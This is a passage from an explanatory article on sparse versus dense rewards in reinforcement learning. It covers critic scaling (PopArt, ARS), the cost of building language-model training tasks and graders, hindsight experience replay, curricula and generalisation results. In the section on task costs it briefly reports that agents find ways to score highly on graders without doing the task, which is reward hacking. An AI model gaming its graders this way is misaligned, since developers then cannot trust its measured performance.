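| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

All three methods do better with the second set. McLean and colleagues write that the first set gets more difficult as the number of tasks grows, but these methods gain less from the second set on fifty tasks than on ten. MOORE's last figure is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 72.0%.

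The benchmark's developers replaced the first rewards without documenting the change, and researchers went on to compare results from different versions. In one published comparison on ten tasks, MOORE scored 88.7% with the second set of rewards, while Soft Modularization scored 71.8% with the first. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the second set, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher. Revising a reward can therefore make earlier results useless for comparison, a problem that the account above leaves out.

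### Why unequal rewards harm a shared critic

McLean and colleagues think the second rewards work better mainly because they make the critic easier to train. In these methods, all the tasks share one critic, which predicts future reward. Suppose a new critic predicts 0 for two tasks whose true returns are 10 and 1,000. Training reduces the squared error, whose gradient with respect to the prediction is proportional to the error. The gradient is therefore a hundred times as large for the second task as for the first.

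The critic then learns features that suit the second task, and its predictions for the first remain poor. The agent uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, so it learns the first task badly. Its attempts at that task produce less useful experience, which makes the critic's predictions harder to correct.

Some algorithms are less sensitive to the choice of rewards. McLean and colleagues also tested MAML, a method for adapting quickly to new tasks, and found no significant difference between the two sets of rewards. They suggest this is because MAML predicts future reward with a simple formula that it refits to each new batch of experience.

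A 0-or-1 reward doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent may satisfy one goal for 400 steps and another for only five. According to *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), how strongly a task affects training depends on the scale of its rewards, how sparse they are, and how good the agent already is at the task. The last two change as the agent learns, so no designer can set the right scale in advance.

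*TOPPO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten Meta-World tasks, using the second, more even set of rewards. The largest update to the critic from one task was typically 497 times the smallest. For the policy network, the ratio was only 4.1, because the algorithm already rescaled those updates separately for each task.

Hessel and colleagues' solution, PopArt, also rescales the critic's targets. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each task's returns and trains the critic to predict:

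(return − mean) / standard deviation

PopArt normalizes each task's returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A return of 500 becomes 1 in a task whose returns average 400 with a standard deviation of 100, as does a return of 7 in a task whose returns average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that the critic's predictions on the original scale stay the same.

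Hessel and colleagues trained one agent on 57 Atari games, whose scores vary widely. A common remedy at the time was to clip every reward to a small range, which can teach an agent to collect many small rewards instead of a few large ones. They tested PopArt, which normalizes returns separately for each game. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the agent's median score from 60% to 111% of human performance. With unclipped rewards, it raised the median from 0.3% to 107%.

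On Meta-World, such a method can replace some careful reward writing, but not all of it. Li and colleagues raised the success rate on all 50 tasks with the first rewards from 62% to 79% by adding PopArt to an otherwise identical method. With the second rewards, the same addition gained only 0.3 percentage points, so people had already done by hand most of what PopArt does automatically. But their full method still did better with the second rewards, at about 91% compared with 79%, because automatic scaling can't fix a reward that guides the agent badly.

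Cho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ARS*, adjust the rewards themselves. Their method, adaptive reward scaling, uses the history of each task's rewards to keep the tasks balanced as training goes on. It also resets the networks periodically, to stop them from overfitting. Li and colleagues list these published results for Meta-World with the second rewards:

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | Ten worst of the 50 tasks |
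|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-task agent | 69.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Adaptive reward scaling | 97.3% | 65.9% | 9.1% |

The two agents' networks are the same size, so a larger network doesn't explain the improvement. SISRel, the laboratory behind the method, says no one had solved the ten-task benchmark before. But the method combines rescaling with resets, so these figures don't show how much either contributes. The hardest tasks remained mostly unsolved. Li and colleagues raised the success rate on the ten worst tasks to 56.5%, and their largest single gain came from a standard technique that stabilises the critic's hidden layers but doesn't equalise the tasks' scales.

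Language models have a similar problem when developers train them with several rewards at once, for example for a correct answer, the right format and a short response. GRPO learns from a reward only when the answers in a group receive different scores. If each of G answers passes a yes-or-no check with probability p, the chance of this is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of 16 answers, a check that half the answers pass provides a signal in nearly every group, while a check that 1% pass provides one in about 15% of groups. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore give the rarer signal more weight, in proportion to the square root of how many times rarer it is, which is about 2.6 in this example. Their models learned the required format in up to 26% fewer training steps and a length limit in up to 65% fewer, though final performance was similar to existing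 methods.

With automatic rescaling, designers can do much of the tuning between tasks once, instead of repeating it for each new task. Because rescaling works for both sparse and dense rewards, it weakens the argument that designers need 0-or-1 rewards to keep tasks on a common scale.

### What language-model tasks cost

A sparse reward for a language-model agent may depend only on the final result, but the check on that result can still take a lot of work to specify. Each task needs an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. For a software bug, the grader can run a set of tests. For a request to find the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website, the grader can compare the agent's answer with the listings.

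Barber and Denain (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information on this market from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks. Several gave a price of $200 to $2,000 per task. In rare cases, a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. At the usual prices, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

Besides the grader, this price covers the instruction, the starting state, difficulty testing, and the supplier's supervision and quality control. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The software that the agent works in can add to the cost. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000. If 300 tasks share the Slack copy, it adds about $1,000 to the cost of each.

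Interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard, partly because some may let a language model do the work. Graders also need repeated revision, because agents find ways to get high scores without doing the task.

A new task's difficulty also needs checking. Interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, so a person who hasn't seen the solution has to try it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Tasks lose their value as the model improves, so developers have to keep buying new ones.

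Barber and Denain compare these prices with the cost of the computing used in training, which Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates at about $2,400 per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400.

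On this estimate, computing for 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million, and buying the tasks would add between 8% and 83%. Barber and Denain present the figure as current spending, but Erdil and colleagues meant it as a forecast for about a year after August 2025, by which time they expected attempts to be five times as long. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they reported when they made the forecast, the same calculation gives $480 per task instead of $2,400. The $15 was also the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4, not the cost of running it.

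Erdil and colleagues conclude that AI companies should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, since training on a poor task wastes computing power. Their own company would benefit from this spending. The argument is a good reason to check tasks carefully, but it doesn't show that people have to write them.

### Tasks written by language models

Language models can now write tasks and graders at a small fraction of these prices. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a system that generates office and cloud-computing tasks, with answers computed from the starting state. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes one that builds imitation apps with graders in code. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines existing environments so that their data and tools can support more tasks, and *AutoDataBench* (2026) compares five language-model agents as task writers. Their published costs all leave something out:

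| System | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoGym* | $2 to $8 per task | A one-time check by people |
| *GUI-GENESIS* | $0.27 per task | Repair of the 17% that failed the system's own check |
| *CrossEnv* | About 4,000 tokens per candidate task | Turning candidates into finished tasks and deciding which to accept |
| *AutoDataBench* | $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task | Trial attempts and the judge |

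These figures mostly leave out checking. They show that the cost of writing a task has fallen to a few dollars or less, but not that the cost of a reliable task has fallen as far. GUI-GENESIS kept the tasks that failed its check, so nearly 200 of its 1,118 tasks had known faults or unconfirmed graders. AutoDataBench's figure includes the cost of rejected tasks, but spending more didn't reliably produce better tasks. Two of the agents had almost the same quality score, although one cost 2.3 times as much per usable task.

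The comparison with human experts is also rough. *AutoGym* estimates that expert work costs $500 to $1,000 per task, which is within Barber and Denain's range. It also assumes that a task takes an expert 1 to 1.5 hours, which implies a rate of at least $330 an hour.

Some of the checking can be automatic. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, explains that hand-made tasks are expensive because the instruction, the starting state and the reward all have to agree. Its system requires every grader R to satisfy two conditions:

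R(starting state) = 0 and R(completed state) = 1

Checking that a grader gives 0 at the start and 1 for the correct solution catches graders that reward an agent for doing nothing or reject a correct solution, but it can miss graders that accept a wrong one. Suppose the task is to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader only checks for a new sheet called "Revenue". That grader would pass, but it would also give 1 for an empty sheet with the right name. The system therefore has a second stage that tests each grader against the instruction and repairs it.

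*CrossEnv* reports further tests on a sample of 100 finished tasks. Every reference solution received full marks. In the subsets tested, leaving out a required step always prevented a full score, and rearranging steps that could come in any order made no difference. Tests like these take little effort to run on every task, but they can't reveal a requirement that the task's writer forgot.

Even a grader with no learned parts may need revision. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to find faults in the setup of a training run. A program computes the right answers and gives partial credit. In an early version, the prompts gave the answers away, and a simple program that looked for keywords got a perfect score. After this was fixed, the keyword program scored 0.296. All 1,877 tasks came from a generator,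 so a fix to the generator could correct them all at once. If the tasks had been written separately, someone might have had to inspect each one.

### When a sparse reward costs less

Some requirements are hard to put into a program, however much work goes into it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task may pass the tests, though some have a better design. A learned judge might recognise good design, and most of the work of building one goes into examples and training, which many tasks can share. The shared reward agent that Ma, Luo and colleagues trained is a partial example, since it still needs a success condition for each task.

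Suppose a judge costs $100,000 to build and $100 per task to test, while a program check costs $600 per task to write and test. The judge saves $500 on each task and becomes cheaper after 200 tasks. But if testing the judge properly also costs $600 per task, the savings disappear and the $100,000 is never recovered. The choice therefore depends on how much testing the judge needs on each new task.

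A sparse reward usually takes the least work to specify when a program can read success from the state or check the finished result. For example, a program can read a block's position from a simulator or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. The designer of a dense reward for the same task has to write the guidance and usually needs the success test too, to check whether the guidance leads to success. Meta-World's developers used success rates to decide when a shaped reward was good enough, and Eureka uses them to choose between rewards written by a language model.

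## Whether agents can find rewards that are rarely paid

A success condition may take only one line of code, but an agent learns nothing from it until an attempt succeeds. Sparse rewards worked well in Yawning Titan, where the defenders began in or near the rewarded state, but poorly on ManiSkill's tabletop tasks, where the arm starts far from success. Whether a sparse reward is practical depends on how often the agent can earn it early in training and how the training program handles failed attempts.

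### How learning time grows with distance

Vastola and Rajan analysed a task simple enough to solve with equations. An agent has to finish on a target. It receives some information about the target, then commits to a sequence of velocities, whose sum determines where it stops. Its return is a bonus for finishing close to the target, minus a small penalty for effort. The bonus is sparse in space, because it follows a bell curve and is almost zero a few widths away from the target, and sparse in time, because the agent gets it only after its last move.

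The agent explores by adding random noise to each velocity. It learns with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that strengthens actions in proportion to the return that followed them. Let d be the distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint when training starts. Let w be the effective width of the target, which includes the spread caused by the noise. In the simplest version, the target never moves and effort costs almost nothing. The training time needed to bring the error down to ε widths is then:

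t = C × [Ei(½(d/w)²) − Ei(½ε²)]

C depends on the learning rate, the bonus size, the target width and the number of dimensions. Ei is the exponential integral, which grows roughly like eˣ/x for large x.

Suppose w is 1 and ε is 0.1. From a distance of 2, the bracket is 4.95 + 4.72, or about 9.7. From a distance of 4, it is 440.4 + 4.72, or about 445. Doubling the distance from 2 to 4 therefore multiplies the training time by about 46, while doubling it from 1 to 2 less than doubles the time. The difference arises because the strength of the learning signal depends on the agent's chance of hitting the target, which falls by a factor of about 400 between distances of 2 and 4.

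Shrinking the target has a similar effect to moving it away, since both raise d/w. In the model, hitting a smaller target earns a larger bonus, which partly offsets this, but far from the target the exponential term still dominates. Time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because the agent has to get every coordinate right at once.

The formula doesn't include the number of steps, and in simulations with 500 random seeds, learning time hardly changed when Vastola and Rajan divided the same task into more steps. Only the sum of the movements affects the bonus, so an attempt that lands near the target provides useful information about every step. More steps add a second phase of learning, because the agent first reaches the target by a crooked path, then straightens the path to save effort. If the effort penalty pulls on the path a tenth as strongly as the bonus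 pulls on the endpoint, the endpoint error shrinks 11 times as fast as the crookedness. Both shrink exponentially, so the straightening phase is short compared with the search for a distant target.

The finding about steps depends on strong assumptions. The agent chooses all its moves in advance, so an early move never changes what it can do later. Separate parameters control each step, and the policy is linear. Vastola and Rajan also scale the starting parameters so that the typical distance to the target doesn't depend on the number of steps. The equations describe an average over many episodes, which removes the noise that usually makes it hard to tell which of many actions led to a reward. They don't claim that the model explains reward sparsity in every environment.

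In many real tasks, extra steps also make success rarer. If an agent must do five things in order and has a one in ten chance of doing each by accident, it succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. In the model's terms, that task is both long and spatially sparse. The model therefore shows that a late reward can be harmless when the agent earns it often, but not that long tasks are easy.

### Turning failed attempts into successful ones

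Hindsight experience replay, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, gets around the problem by changing the goal after the attempt. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

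1. Choose a goal and a starting state, and let the agent try to reach the goal.
2. Store each step of the attempt, along with the goal and the reward it earned.
3. Pick other goals that the agent did reach during the attempt. Work out what each step would have earned under those goals, and store these versions too.
4. Train the agent on a random sample of everything stored.

The first test used a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets −1 for every step on which the rows differ. Suppose there are four bits, the start is 0000 and the target is 1011. The agent flips the second bit, the third, the second again and the fourth, which produces 0100, 0110, 0010 and 0011. None of these matches the target, so the agent earns −1 four times and has no reason to prefer one flip to another. If the training program replaces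 the target with 0011, the last flip earns 0 instead. The agent now has an example of how to reach a target, and its neural network can apply what it learns to other targets.

With a standard learning algorithm, the agent could solve this task for rows of up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 arrangements. With hindsight replay, it easily solved rows of 50 bits, which allow more than 10¹⁵ arrangements. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a bonus for visiting new states wouldn't help, because there are far too many states to visit.

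They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a mark, hit a puck so that it slid to a mark beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was 0 when the object was close enough to its goal and −1 otherwise. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay. The same learning algorithm solved none without it, and adding a bonus for reaching new states brought only some progress on sliding the puck. The best replacement goals were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight of them for each stored step. Positions picked at random from all of training worked worst.

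Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with several shaped ones based on the distance between the object and its goal. Agents trained with these rewards solved none of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. They suggest two reasons. The shaped rewards depend on how close the object is to the goal, while success depends only on whether it ends up within a certain distance. The shaped rewards also penalise the arm for knocking the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

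This is weaker evidence against dense rewards than it may appear. The shaped rewards measured only the object's distance from its goal, though a few variants also rewarded moving the gripper towards the object. One version rewarded each reduction in distance, much as potential-based shaping does, but it replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the shaped rewards that had worked on difficult manipulation tasks were usually more complicated than theirs. Agents trained with Meta-World's later rewards, which also cover gripping, reached high success rates on most of its 50 tasks.

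A more recent comparison used a better shaped reward. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control up to eight robot arms in a crowded workspace. The arms must bring their tips to 40 positions, each at a set angle, and any arm can take any position in any order. The reward at each step is the increase in the share of positions reached, minus a penalty for each arm that is about to collide. After a failed episode, the program creates an imaginary one in which some of the target positions lie on paths the arms took. Lai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that adding these imaginary episodes worked about as well as "even a well-tuned shaped reward", so they used no shaping.

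RoboBallet suggests that hindsight replay can save engineers the work of shaping a reward without making the agent worse. But its task suits the method unusually well, because a moving arm always reaches some position that can replace the goal it missed. An arm that has to move a block may never touch it, and then the replacement goal is the place where the block already was. RoboBallet's reward is also less sparse than a single success test, since the agent can earn part of it up to 40 times per episode and the collision penalty gives feedback in between.

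Hindsight replay also needs a reward function that accepts any goal, and a program that can tell from a state which goal the agent has reached. Goal-conditioned tasks such as moving a block to a mark provide both, but mathematics problems usually don't, because a wrong answer to one problem is seldom the right answer to another problem worth solving.

Training on many goals can make a sparse reward easier to find. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a robot arm learned faster when the goal varied between episodes than when it stayed fixed, and they recommend varying it even if only one goal matters. Vastola and Rajan found a similar effect in their equations. When the target's position varies widely between episodes, the agent's endpoints spread out early in training and it hits the target more often. Learning time then grows polynomially with distance instead of exponentially.

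### Starting closer to the reward

A designer can also keep success within reach by making the task easier at first. In Vastola and Rajan's model, this means adjusting the exploration noise during training. While the agent is far from the target, it varies its endpoint widely along the line towards the target, and it reduces the variation as it gets closer. With this curriculum, training time grows with the cube of the distance. The table applies their two formulas to a target of width 1 and a final error of 0.1, with times in arbitrary units:

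| Starting distance | Time without curriculum | Time with curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 34 |
| 4 | 445 | 74 |
| 5 | 23,600 | 141 |

The curriculum makes little difference up to a distance of 3 and is slightly slower at 2, because its rule maximises the expected return at each moment rather than the speed of learning. At a distance of 5, it is more than 160 times as fast as learning without it. But the rule needs the exact distance and direction to the target, which a designer could use to write a dense reward instead. The result is therefore a best case for curricula without that information.

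Practical curricula use the agent's success rate as a guide, as XLand's filter did when it changed the mix of training tasks. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple curriculum on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to cross 20 kinds of terrain, such as stairs, stepping stones and high boxes, each with ten levels of difficulty. It always started on the easiest level and moved to a harder one after completing at least 80% of the course.

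On the hard version of the benchmark, a standard multi-task agent completed 54.5% of the course without the curriculum and 68.1% with it. Across the eight methods tested, the curriculum added an average of about 10 percentage points, with gains ranging from under 3 to almost 14. Methods designed to share knowledge between tasks did little on their own to improve exploration. Joshi and colleagues report that agents trained without the curriculum tended to become too cautious on difficult terrain.

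The robot's reward is described as sparse, but the robot earns it by moving forward towards the next waypoint, so it varies during the attempt. The robot had also already learned to walk on flat ground. The experiment is good evidence that an easy start helps on hard tasks, but weaker evidence about rewards that an agent hardly ever earns.

In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) tested a curriculum with a true 0-or-1 reward. Their method needs one demonstration of each task. If the demonstration shows an arm putting a peg into a hole, the program first places the simulated arm where it was near the end of the demonstration, with the peg almost in. Even a poor policy will sometimes succeed from there. Once the agent succeeds reliably, the program moves the starting point a little earlier in the demonstration and repeats this until the agent can do the whole task.

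At that point the agent can solve the task only from positions like the one in the demonstration. A second curriculum then moves the objects and the arm to other starting positions. The agent practises most from positions where it sometimes succeeds, then from those where it never does, and least from those where it nearly always succeeds. FlashRFCL also includes extra starting positions close to the demonstration, which matters most when the computer can run only a few simulations at once.

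Choi and colleagues tested the method on 14 ManiSkill tasks, including 11 tabletop tasks and two with a humanoid robot. Its average success rate approached 100% within an hour, while three other methods that learn from demonstrations were slower and depended more on the number of demonstrations. The method worked almost as well when a demonstration recorded only a sequence of simulator states, without the demonstrator's actions.

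This changes how to interpret the RDA experiments, in which agents trained on the success condition alone succeeded only 17% of the time. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but FlashRFCL shows that agents can learn many such tasks from a sparse reward if they start in the right places. The main obstacle was finding the reward, and one example of success was enough for agents to find it.

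The method requires setting the environment to arbitrary states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot. It also needs a demonstration of each task, and Choi and colleagues train a separate agent for each task. A person could provide the 50 demonstrations needed for a benchmark like Meta-World, but XLand has millions of tasks, so its demonstrations would have to come from a program or from agents that had already learned similar tasks.

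### How many early successes are enough

Before training starts, a designer can check whether a sparse reward is likely to work. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave agents a reward of −1 for every step until they reached the goal. They let an untrained agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In simulated tasks, this count was a good predictor of whether training would succeed.

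From these results, they judged that about ten successes in 20,000 steps would be enough. Their algorithm trains on batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate roughly one batch in eight contains a successful step. The rule of thumb depends on these settings, and a different algorithm may need more or fewer successes. The test is quick, though, since a robot that acts ten times a second completes 20,000 steps in about 35 minutes.

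The designer can also help the agent reach the goal more often, without changing the reward, by adjusting how long it may try before it restarts from a new position. The agent rarely has time to reach the goal if the limit is too short, but may spend most of its time stuck somewhere unhelpful if the limit is too long. After choosing a suitable limit, Vasan and colleagues trained four kinds of real robot from camera images with the −1 reward, and each learned its task within two to three hours.

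A similar threshold applies to language models, but separately for each task. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts fail or all succeed. A single success among failures is enough to provide a training signal. If one attempt succeeds and 63 fail, the successful one gets an advantage of about 7.9 and the others get about −0.13 each.

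For G independent attempts with success rate p, the chance of a mixed group, which contains both successes and failures, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. With groups of 64, this gives:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 70% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 94% of the groups would be wasted. A group would need about 1,300 attempts to have a 73% chance of being mixed. At $7.50 an attempt, the price Erdil and colleagues assumed, that group would cost nearly $10,000 instead of $480.

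The suggestion to drop a task once the model passes 70% of the time is better explained by the model having less left to learn from the task than by the formula. At that rate, almost every group of 64 attempts still contains both passes and failures.

### A sparse reward on easy and hard puzzles

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a sparse reward on a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In the maze task, the video has to show a path from start to finish that doesn't cross any walls. In FlowFree, it has to join pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap. After the model had learned from videos of correct solutions, the researchers trained it with groups of 16 attempts. A program gave each video a reward of 1 if it solved the puzzle and 0 if it didn't.

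They compared this with a dense reward that gave partial credit. For FlowFree, 35% of the credit was for leaving the original dots in place, 30% for keeping each colour in one connected piece, 20% for filling the grid and 15% for valid paths between dots. These are the success rates on 1,000 new puzzles of each kind:

| Puzzle | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
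| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

On mazes, the sparse reward worked about as well as the dense one, with a difference of only seven puzzles in 1,000. On FlowFree, the sparse reward achieved almost nothing, while partial credit more than tripled the success rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model succeeded too rarely on the harder puzzles for a success-only reward to guide it.

The average success rate doesn't fully explain this. If the model had a 2.4% chance on every FlowFree puzzle, about 32% of its groups of 16 would be mixed, which should have been enough for some progress. But the chance probably varies from puzzle to puzzle. Suppose the model solved 3% of the puzzles 80% of the time and never solved the rest. Its average would still be 2.4%, but only about 3% of the groups would be mixed, all from puzzles it already solved most of the time. To predict whether a sparse reward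 will work, a developer should therefore measure the success rate on each task, because the average doesn't show whether there are many tasks the model never solves.

One remedy is partial credit, which a developer can limit to groups with no successes, as VeriGate does. A developer can also start with easier puzzles or first train longer on correct solutions. In this experiment, though, doubling the number of passes through the solution videos raised the FlowFree success rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

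### When the agent can learn from either reward

A dense reward may save time even when the agent finds the sparse one. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained agents to line up crystals for X-ray experiments, a job that usually requires an experienced person. The agent sees the pattern of spots that the crystal produces and chooses two angles for rotating the crystal. It succeeds when one of the crystal's main axes is within five degrees of the beam.

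The reward for each step depends on how much closer the crystal has come to the nearest suitable axis:

r = 100 × (previous angle − new angle) / (starting angle × √t)

Here t is the step number. If the crystal starts 60 degrees away, a rotation that brings it 10 degrees closer earns 16.7 points on the first step but only 8.3 on the fourth, which encourages the agent to hurry. The agent also gets 100 points if it succeeds within 50 steps. Oppliger and colleagues found that agents learned faster and more reliably with this reward than with a constant penalty for every step.

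The dense reward was easy to provide because the agents trained in a simulator, where the angle to the target is always available. The trained agents aligned real crystals from the spots alone, taking on average one or two more steps than in simulation. For crystals with fewer suitable axes, the team also used a curriculum that started within 15 degrees of the target and widened the range each time the success rate passed 90%. The curriculum reduced the number of steps the trained agents needed.

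Faster learning doesn't always lead to a better agent. Vasan and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch a target. With a dense reward based on distance, the arm learned quickly. With a reward of −1 per step, it learned more slowly and less steadily, but its final policies reached a large target about three times as fast as those trained with the dense reward, and a small target about twice as fast. On the small target, they also earned more of the dense reward than the agents that had trained on it.

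However, the two rewards came with different rules. Under the −1 reward, an episode ended only when the arm stopped on the target, while episodes with the dense reward always lasted 1,000 steps and didn't require the arm to stop. Some of the improvement may come from those rules and not from the sparsity of the reward. Vasan and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for each step on the target and 0 otherwise, also in 1,000-step episodes. When they compared the resulting policies with those trained with the dense reward on time spent at the target, the new policies did about as well or slightly better. They did worse than the policies trained with −1 per step.

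## How the choice of reward affects performance on new tasks

A designer who trains one agent for many tasks usually wants it to handle tasks it hasn't practised. A task can be new in different ways. The block may start in a position the robot arm hasn't encountered. The goal may be one the arm has never pursued but that the goal language can express. Or the task may be of a new kind, such as opening a drawer after training only on blocks.

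Results from ALFWorld, a text simulation of six kinds of household chore, suggest that new kinds of chore are much harder for agents than new rooms. *AttnSR* (2026) lists three training methods whose agents completed 93% to 96% of chores in familiar rooms and 91% to 97% in unfamiliar ones. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents trained on four kinds of chore with ordinary reinforcement learning then tried the other two. They succeeded 58.1% of the time at cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and 36.0% of the time at placing two objects. The agents differ between the papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a high score in new rooms is weak evidence that an agent can do new kinds of chore.

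Supporters of sparse rewards expect agents trained with them to do better on new tasks. An agent rewarded only for the result can find a method that works in many situations, while one rewarded for particular steps may learn a method that works only on the training tasks. Supporters of dense rewards expect those to transfer better, because steps such as gripping a handle recur in many tasks. They also argue that frequent feedback makes learning more stable, so the agent picks up fewer accidental habits from a few lucky successes. XLand's agents and the MITRE and NSA defenders did well on some new tasks after training with sparse rewards, but neither team trained a dense-reward agent for comparison. The DrS experiments tested whether a learned reward, rather than a trained agent, works on new objects.

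### Learning a new task within minutes

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team made new tasks harder by adding rules to XLand that replace some objects with others, like the rules in XLand-MiniGrid. Some or all of these rules may be hidden from the agent, AdA, which earns reward only while its goal is met.

AdA gets several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. It can try different pairs of objects in the first trial, remember which pair led to a dead end, and go straight to the right one later. Its network's weights stay fixed during the test because it has already learned in training how to experiment and use what it finds.

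The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks outside its training set, and it improved with more trials on over 80% of them. On 30 human-designed tasks, its score rose with practice about as quickly as human players' scores did, although the players reported a lag in the controls. AdA failed a task that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA seems to handle new combinations of familiar elements better than new kinds of problem.

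Unlike the original XLand agents, AdA also receives the reward from the previous step as an input. It can use this reward to find out whether a guess was right, but only if the reward function is still available on the new task. This is much easier to arrange in a simulator than on a real robot.

The AdA experiments show that a sparse reward is enough to train an agent that adapts to a very wide range of tasks. Unlike the XLand team, the Adaptive Agents Team didn't use shaping rewards even in the early stages. They did need a curriculum, since agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse. Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores on new tasks. But the team never trained AdA with a dense reward, so the results don't show whether it would have adapted better or worse with one.

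The same general approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, also works for language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, its success rates on the two unfamiliar kinds of chore were about 23 and 14 percentage points higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Dense rewards with new instructions and layouts

*ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing the same agent trained with and without dense rewards. The agent, a small vision-language model that had already learned from recorded examples, was trained on two benchmarks, one with household chores that often take 20 or more steps and one with shorter tasks for a robot arm. The tests used instructions that were absent from training and require common sense or spatial awareness. The setting and the available actions stayed the same, so these tasks are closer to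 new goals than to new kinds of task.

The dense reward adds two parts to the reward for success. The agent earns credit the first time it reaches each subgoal, such as meeting one of the conditions that make up a chore. It also gains or loses points for its behaviour. In the household tasks, it loses points for impossible actions, such as picking up an object when its hand is full, and in the arm tasks, it earns points for accurately describing the objects in view.

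Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, studied changes in starting conditions. They took a robot model that had learned from demonstrations and tested it with the camera or the initial layout altered. Their dense reward follows three phases. The robot earns points as its gripper approaches the object, then as the object approaches its destination, and finally as the gripper moves away. In the first two phases, the reward for a step is:

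r = λ × (previous distance − new distance)

The constant λ sets the size of the reward, and moving away again costs the robot as much as it gained.

These are the success rates in the two studies:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on success only | Trained with dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, new types of instruction | 47% | 46% | 60% |
| Robot arm, new types of instruction | 32.3% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
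| Robot arm, altered camera or layout | 83.3% | 77.5% | 83.0% |

On the household chores, training with the sparse reward didn't improve the agent's performance on new instructions, while the dense reward added 13 points. On the shorter arm tasks, the sparse reward produced most of the improvement, and the dense reward added only another 2.1 points, or about two tasks if the test set had 96, as the scores suggest. Neither subgoal rewards nor behaviour rewards helped much on their own.

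Search agents show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), removing the rewards for individual turns reduced scores by 3.9% on questions that need one piece of information and by 15.2% on questions that need several.

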